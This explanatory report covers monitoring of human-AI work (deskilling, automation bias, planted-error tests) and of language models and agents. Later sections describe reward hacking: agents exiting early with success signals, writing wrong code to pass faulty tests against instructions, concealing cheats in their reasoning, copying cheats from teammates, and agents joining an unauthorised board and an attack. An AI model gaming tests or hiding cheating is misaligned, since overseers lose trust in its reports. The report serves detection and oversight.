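The kind of help matters too. In experiments on tasks such as flying and controlling industrial processes, more automation usually improves results while it works and worsens them when people suddenly have to take over. This trade-off grows most sharply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. An AI that lists possible drug interactions is therefore probably safer in this respect than one that recommends approval. However, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces.

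### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that tested people's maths skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. The rest were randomly given an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and were told how accurate it was. The table shows results for the last 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback.

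| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

As the model predicts, recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time and followed more of its advice than those with the 75% AI. Their decisions were one percentage point less accurate, but chance could easily explain that difference. On a scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the group with the 75% AI did better, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a better AI reduces effort, but weak evidence that it worsens decisions.

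Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so the recruiters lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. They rejected 26% of its advice although only 15% was wrong, so at least 11 of every 26 rejections were mistakes. More checking would not have helped unless they also became better at telling good advice from bad. Collins notes that the instructions praised the two AIs in different words, which may have caused the difference in behaviour. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

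### When a person improves on the AI

The recruiters' results fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from another research team, in which the AI was equally accurate:

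| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A deployment could pass from the first pattern to the second as its AI improves or its staff lose skill. The human check would then be doing harm, though the AI would not be harmful compared with having no AI, since people spotted fake reviews better with it than without it. A deployer who can let the AI decide alone should therefore measure that option too. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the more useful comparison is with people working unaided.

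People may do better with AI if they can learn when it is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out the right answers, and the typical study lasted one session of about 30 cases. Among experiments where the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone if participants got feedback, and 0.31 worse if they did not. The 0.30 estimate is uncertain, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that these short experiments show how well experienced staff could do. At work, though, feedback can take years, and a doctor who misses a growth during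 an examination may never hear about it.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

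*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
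| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

The last row is just as important for anyone who monitors a deployment. A hospital that compared days with and without AI would conclude that the AI helped doctors find adenomas in about three more patients per 100. But doctors with AI found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 than the same doctors had before it arrived. Chance could explain either of these smaller differences. If they are real, the AI looked helpful only because it had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. This is the carry-over problem of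 switchback experiments, and randomly assigning days does not remove it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that it may have inflated the benefits reported in some randomised trials of these tools.

However, the study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. The patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and the doctors may have hurried, but there are no data on how long they spent looking.

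Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would happen if their autumn rates had been high by chance. Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which chance could explain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

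It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The average number of *advanced* adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but these are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate change.

A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. It measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

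| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed clearly from its rate before they had it. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

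The two studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors worked without it on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. If doctors look less carefully while they are used to AI's help but recover after they stop using it, both results could be right. The fall in the Polish study would then reflect a change of habit rather than a lasting loss of skill. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it.

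### Students who practised with a chatbot

A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that AI can weaken unaided performance, though in people who were still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some used GPT Base, an interface similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers. The rest had only traditional resources such as textbooks (Knowledge at Wharton). The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

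Bastani and colleagues found that AI improved students' results while they had it. When the students later worked without it, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor showed almost none of this harm. The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" and practised less of the reasoning themselves.

A school that tracked only practice scores would have seen GPT Base as a success. The students were learning new material, so the experiment does not show that people forget skills they already have. It is more relevant to trainee doctors or junior programmers than to experts with decades of practice. The difference between the two tools suggests that the harm depends on whether the AI does the work for the learner.

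### Gradual decline, sudden discovery

None of these studies tracked individuals closely enough to show whether the decline is gradual or abrupt. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked at different speeds within an hour of learning how accurate their AI was, so effort can change quickly. Skills probably fade over weeks or months. People also differ in how fast they change, which would smooth the average for a whole workforce. A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than an abrupt one, although the loop between trust and checking could speed it up.

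Managers can still discover the problem suddenly. When the AI is right, as the new AI is 95% of the time, a careful pharmacist and one who approves everything produce the same results. Suppose a faulty update raises the AI's error rate from 5% to 25%. A pharmacist who catches 80% of errors would let mistakes through on 5% of prescriptions, but one who catches 40% would let them through on 15%. Managers would date the problem to the update, although the share of errors the pharmacist caught had already fallen by half before then.

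Withdrawing the AI can reveal lost skill in the same way. Suppose that without AI the pharmacist would once have let through 25 errors per 1,000, but would now let through 40. With the new AI and less checking, 30 get through. A short trial withdrawal would raise errors from 30 to 40, suggesting that the AI prevents ten errors per 1,000, but it adds five compared with a pharmacy that never adopted it.

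The usual statistics may not reveal any of this, because too much trust can also remove the untreated cases needed to monitor the model's accuracy. A deployer therefore has to measure how people rely on the model as well as how accurate it is.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure how well people check an automated system is to plant known errors in what they see. In airport security, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. A pharmacy's software could likewise show a wrong verdict occasionally. It would have to correct the verdict as soon as the pharmacist decided, before anyone handed over the drugs.

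Suppose long experience shows that staff normally catch 80% of planted errors, and the pharmacy wants to detect a fall to 60%. It needs to plant 35 errors. Staff would normally miss about seven, so the pharmacy raises an alarm if they miss 12 or more. This rule has an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 3% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

If the pharmacy has no well-established normal rate, it has to compare two periods. The formula for hold-out groups gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24)/0.2² = 78, or about 80 planted errors in each period. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, would take about 290 in each.

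The pharmacy can also use a betting test to check the results after every planted error. An imaginary gambler starts with £1. Each miss doubles the gambler's money and each catch multiplies it by 0.75, which is a fair bet at a catch rate of 80%. If the rate is 60% from the start, the money typically grows to £20 after about 30 planted errors.

Real errors would give the same information much more slowly. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes 35 errors in 700 prescriptions, and an expert would have to recheck all 700 to find them.

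The number of tests limits what a deployer can learn about individuals. If ten pharmacists each see one planted error a week, the team reaches 35 tests in three and a half weeks, but each pharmacist takes eight months to reach that number. In the meantime, the team's average can hide one person's failures. If one of the ten catches nothing and the others each catch 80%, the average is 72%.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, staff will catch them and still miss the AI's subtler mistakes. Frequent tests may make people more careful, so the measured detection rate may hold only while the tests continue, which is a reason to continue them. Telling people afterwards whether they caught each error gives them some of the feedback that most of the experiments lacked. Staff should know that the tests exist and are meant to check the whole arrangement, or they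 may spend their effort on spotting tests.

### Overrides, time and unaided sessions

Override rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacist overrode the old AI on 8% of prescriptions. With the new AI, the rate should fall to 4% if the pharmacist checks as carefully as before, but it falls to 2% if the pharmacist becomes complacent. A manager who sees only the fall from 8% to 2% might credit the AI for all of it. To know what rate to expect, the pharmacy needs the AI's error rate, which it can estimate by having someone recheck a random sample of the AI's verdicts without seeing the pharmacist's decisions. The pharmacy then needs about 1,140 prescriptions in each period to distinguish 4% from 2%. A high override rate is not necessarily good either, since many of the recruiters' overrides were mistakes.

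A drop in time per decision may be an earlier warning sign, because people can reduce their effort before any serious error occurs. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study worked faster in the second half of the task without becoming less accurate, so a shorter average may just reflect practice. Very short times are more informative. If a prescription record takes at least 15 seconds to read, a rise in three-second approvals probably means that staff are approving prescriptions without reading the full record. The pharmacy can also check whether staff still take longer over complicated cases than simple ones.

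Neither measure shows what people can do alone. To measure that, the deployer needs scheduled sessions without AI and a record of unaided performance from before the launch. The Polish study was possible only because the centres had both. When outcomes are noisy, the sessions need to cover many cases. By the same formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the launch and 820 after it, far more than one doctor does in a few months. A hospital could instead test each doctor on recorded examinations with known growths, although doctors may look harder when they know they are being tested.

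Unaided sessions may also help people keep their skills, but a deployer should not rely on this. Nearly half of the Polish examinations after the launch took place without AI, and detection in them was still lower than before the launch. Where the AI prevents serious harm, recorded or simulated cases are easier to justify than leaving real patients without it.

Planted errors and unaided tests together help to identify the problem:

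| Catches planted errors | Performs well without AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | No sign of complacency or lost skill |
| Fewer | As before | Complacency or automation bias |
| Fewer | Worse | Lost skill, perhaps with complacency |
| As before | Worse | Staff can still check the work but are losing the ability to do it |

Complacent staff may need more feedback, or a rule that they record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Staff who have lost skill need practice, and the deployer needs a plan for outages in the meantime. If people have never been able to tell the AI's good advice from its bad, neither remedy will help much. The deployer could instead divide the work, so that the AI handles the parts it does better and people handle the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance. On average,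 people and AI together did slightly better in these experiments than the better of the two alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that they did worse.

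## Language models and AI agents

A language model can become less helpful as its developer tries to improve it. Developers train chatbots partly against a *reward model*, a second model whose scores predict which of two answers people would prefer. At first, higher scores usually mean better answers. But the reward model has flaws, and with enough training the chatbot learns to exploit them. If people slightly prefer longer answers, for example, the chatbot may start padding every answer. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and something similar happened in the GPT-4o update.

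### Too much training against an imperfect reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a chatbot's quality rises and then falls as it is optimised against a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised the chatbot against the smaller models.

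They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, true quality followed the curve

R = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gain over the starting chatbot, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is α − β ln d − β, so quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far.

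A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Its curve is R = d(α − βd), which peaks at α/(2β) and reaches zero at twice that distance. The table shows the gain as a share of its peak, and this share is the same for any α and β.

| Distance, as a multiple of the distance at the peak | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
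| Reinforcement learning | 60% | 85% | 100% | 89% | 61% | −30% |
| Best-of-n | 44% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% | −300% |

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting point, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. So if quality peaks after 1,000 steps, the chatbot is back to its starting quality after about 2,700. Best-of-n is safer than the table suggests, because d grows very slowly with n. If quality peaks at 1,000 answers, the developer would have to choose from about 50 billion answers to lose the whole gain.

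True quality declines smoothly, so a developer who measures it several times during training can detect the drop early. The reward model's score keeps rising, so developers can't rely on it to detect the drop.

Larger reward models delayed the peak, but a larger chatbot peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that training a new reward model on fresh feedback k times during the process would move the peak k times as far away, though this can hold only up to a limit.

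More feedback increases the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that this gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the developer can allow roughly twice the divergence and gain about 41% more. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of humans.

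Training a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a reward model, does not avoid overoptimization. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments leave out another source of harm. People may give high ratings to answers that do not serve their interests, as they do with sycophantic chatbots, and collecting more ratings does not correct this.

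### Sudden falls as models become more capable

True quality can also drop abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI systems of different sizes on four simulated tasks, using nine rewards that each differed slightly from the real goal. With five of the rewards, more capable systems did worse on the real goal, and in four of those cases performance fell suddenly.

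One system controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small models merged, which slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the models stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but average journey time also rose because the stopped car never arrived.

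A developer who extrapolated from the small models would have missed the change. The reward was also positively correlated with the real goal in most of the tasks Pan and colleagues examined, so a good correlation beforehand is weak reassurance. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar, simple mathematical example in which training on preferences lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive.

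The drop in these experiments occurred as model size increased, not over time. A deployer who replaces a small model with a large one could therefore cross the threshold in a single update and see a sudden drop.

Recent language models exploit faulty rewards in real programming tasks. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models with tests that a program could pass by cheating, for instance by exiting with a success signal before any test failed. When the instructions described such cheats, the models passed more and more of these tests, but their pass rate stayed near zero on a stricter version that blocked the cheats. Forbidding the cheats delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

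A developer can track the gap between the pass rates on the ordinary and strict tests throughout training. If 80% of programs pass the ordinary tests and 30% pass the strict ones, much of the apparent progress probably isn't real. The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. In another version of the experiment, two of the models hid or disguised nearly all their cheating when writing out their reasoning.

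A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also cause harm outside programming. In 2025, Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat this way then misbehaved on unrelated tasks, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

### Shifts during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In a 2025 experiment by Turner and colleagues, the shift appeared to be abrupt and to coincide with a spike in the gradient, which is the direction and size of the adjustment computed from the training data at each step.

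If a spike reliably preceded the change, a developer could pause training, test the model and return to an earlier copy if necessary. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce the signal. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and sound financial advice, and regularly asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. The misalignment appeared again, but neither the size of the gradient nor changes in its direction reliably coincided with it.

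Recovery was also less durable than it first seemed. About 40 examples of sound advice appeared to correct the model, and further risky advice did not bring the problem back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. A developer who relied on the first result might have believed that a brief correction gave lasting protection.

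Some of the abruptness may come from the measurement. An answer counted as misaligned if another model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. If every answer's score fell steadily from 80 to 20, the share counted as misaligned would jump from 0% to 100% when the scores passed 30. Tracking the average score as well would show the decline earlier.

Most deployers could not use a gradient signal even if it worked, because they receive a finished model, often through an online service. The supplier keeps the training records and intermediate versions. An organisation that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers can see the gradients, but it still needs to test the model's behaviour.

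### Predicting when a conversation turns bad

A model can also begin a conversation well and turn harmful later without any further training. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, propose a formula for when this happens. A language model represents text as lists of numbers. The *dot product* of two lists, found by multiplying them position by position and adding the results, measures how strongly they match. Let B be the average list for a set of good statements, such as "the Earth is round", and D the average for bad ones. The model mixes the conversation so far into one list and continues with whichever of B and D matches the mixture better. The number of good statements before the first bad one is

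n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

rounded up, where the sum covers each part P of the conversation so far and T is a constant. The top line is the conversation's total pull towards good statements. The bottom line is the pull in the other direction that each new good statement adds, which can happen because a dot product also depends on the size of the numbers. If the top line is negative, the first statement is already bad. If good statements match B better than D, good output can continue indefinitely.

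Johnson and Huo give an example with two-number lists: B = (0.8, 0) for good statements, D = (0.9, 0.5) for bad ones, and A = (0.4, −0.3) for a question the user asks both before and after two other remarks. At T = 1, if both remarks are (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards the bad statements, the formula gives 0.14, which rounds up to one good statement before the first bad one. If both are (−0.2, −0.2), it gives 3.3, which rounds up to four. The user's earlier remarks can therefore hasten or delay the change.

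In tests on six models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while a rule that always predicted an immediate bad answer was right in 13. This lead is only weak evidence that the formula is better. Even if the methods differed on only three cases and the formula was right in all of them, two equally good methods would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time.

Both misses involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", a true sentence whose words resemble those of a bad statement. This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor, because good advice often tells people what not to do. The models had only 124 to 410 million parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. Johnson and Huo argue that harmful answers from ChatGPT fit the same pattern, but they could not test the formula on ChatGPT because they had no access to its internal numbers.

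Most deployers lack that access too. They can instead replay a fixed set of long conversations and record the turn of the first harmful answer in each. If the median falls from turn 30 to turn 12 after an update, the new version is less stable in long conversations, whatever the cause.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools, for example by writing and running code. Agents that work in teams read one another's output, which creates a feedback loop that tests of a single agent cannot reveal.

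Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade them to get around the test. Agents could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

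Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Copying does not explain all of this cheating. The planted cheater could directly influence only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents that were free to choose, yet 11% cheated in the next round. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0 to 14%. Neighbours that see the same failures may therefore start cheating independently. The experiments that changed only what agents saw in the record are better evidence of copying.

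On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although each network still had its planted cheater. A threshold could explain the difference, because cheating grows if each cheater leads more than one other agent to cheat, on average, and dies out if the average is below one. But with only two problems, the second may simply have been harder to cheat on.

Hu and colleagues derived such a threshold for agents that use earlier programs as examples. Suppose a small fraction x of the programs that pass the tests are cheats, and each agent reads k of them. The chance that one of those k is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent who sees one cheat produces another, and u the probability that an agent who sees none writes a program that passes. The fraction of cheats in the next round is then about kxθ/u, so each round multiplies it by

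R = kθ/u

R is a feedback gain. With five examples, a 6% chance of copying and a 40% success rate, R is 0.75 and cheating dies out. If harder tasks halve the success rate, R rises to 1.5, and cheating that starts at 1% reaches about 7.6% after five rounds. R can therefore rise above 1, the threshold for cheating to spread, without agents becoming more willing to cheat, because cheats make up a larger share of the total when there is less honest work.

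Models differ widely in how readily they copy cheating. After seeing three programs from a model that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received feedback, it then cheated in 14.5% of cases. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times. A deployer therefore needs to test the exact version it uses, including how that version behaves after a failure.

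*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar threshold. Harmful behaviour spreads if the number of agents to which each affected agent hands its work before someone corrects it, multiplied by the chance that each recipient continues the behaviour, is greater than one. In the paper's tests, four models took harmful actions in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95% when they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work. At 40%, the behaviour would spread if each affected agent handed work to more than 2.5 others. The researchers used a modified model to write the harmful work and did not test whether recipients would pass it on, so they did not observe a full outbreak.

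In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have attracted misbehaving agents as well as causing misbehaviour, which makes it hard to measure afterwards how much misbehaviour spread through it.

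### What a deployer could count

A deployer that runs teams of agents can estimate most of the quantities in these formulas:

- **Readers.** How many agents read each agent's output before anyone corrects it? This includes channels nobody planned. Wu and colleagues found that a common tool for running coding agents put supposedly separate agents on the same network, where one could read the other's files.
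- **Copying.** The deployer can plant a known cheat in a test team's shared record and count how many agents copy it.
- **Honest success.** A falling rate is a warning even before cheating rises.
- **New cases per round.** If the numbers of cheating agents in three successive rounds are 4, 6 and 9, R is about 1.5.
- **Size of outbreaks.** Below the threshold, the average outbreak has 1/(1 − R) cases, the same formula as for trades that trigger other trades, so larger outbreaks suggest that R is approaching 1.

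Growing outbreaks could therefore give an early warning of a slow rise in R, but not of a jump caused by a new model. Small outbreaks also vary a lot by chance, so a deployer would need to record many of them.

To count cheating, the deployer has to detect it by running tests that the agents can't see. Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes such tests. Warnings work better before a cheat is accepted. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already marked it as accepted. Rejecting a cheat is also not enough to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

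### Monitoring model updates

Several of these problems arrive with a new model version, so the best time for a deployer to look for them is before every user has the update.

**Fixed test sets.** The deployer can run the same questions on every version and compare the answers question by question. Suppose the old version fails 2% of questions and the new one fails 3%. If each version gets different questions, the deployer needs about 3,800 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both get the same questions, about 1,560 are enough, assuming the new version fails 1.5% that the old one passes and the old one fails 0.5% that the new one passes.

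The test set should include long conversations, tasks that no honest agent can complete, and shared records that contain a cheat. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the deployer can run part of the set every day and plot the score on a CUSUM chart. Some questions should stay secret and change over time, because a developer who repeatedly selects model versions by test score is optimising for another imperfect reward.

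**Comparison with the previous version.** Pan and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify a harmful system by how much its behavior differed from a trusted system's. On the best task, the detectors gave a harmful system a higher score than an acceptable one 89% of the time. But each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and guessing would score 50%. Improved versions also behave differently, so a large difference is a reason to investigate, not evidence of harm. A deployer could run both versions on 10,000 past requests and have experts read the 200 pairs of answers that differ most, plus 200 random pairs.

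Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. If ten successive updates each make answers 1% worse, each drop may look too small to matter, but the total loss is nearly 10%. The deployer should also compare new versions with a fixed older one, and save that version's answers in case the supplier withdraws it.

**Staged release.** Giving the new version to a small share of users first limits the damage and can reveal problems the tests missed. Suppose the new version causes a serious failure in one conversation in 10,000, and the service handles a million conversations a day. Releasing it to 1% of users gives a 63% chance of at least one failure on the first day and 95% within three days. Someone still has to notice the failure, and harms such as growing dependence on the chatbot take much longer to appear.

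When testing a new version of agents that work together, the deployer should give it to whole teams rather than to randomly chosen agents. Suppose ten agents read each agent's output, and an agent running the new version has a 20% chance of copying a cheat it reads, while the old version never copies. If every agent runs the new version, each cheater leads two others to cheat on average, and the behaviour spreads. If a random 10% of agents run it, only about one of the ten readers could copy the cheat, so each cheater leads to an average of 0.2 new cases and the trial looks safe. Running the new version on a few complete teams would reveal the problem, provided those teams can't pass their work to other teams.
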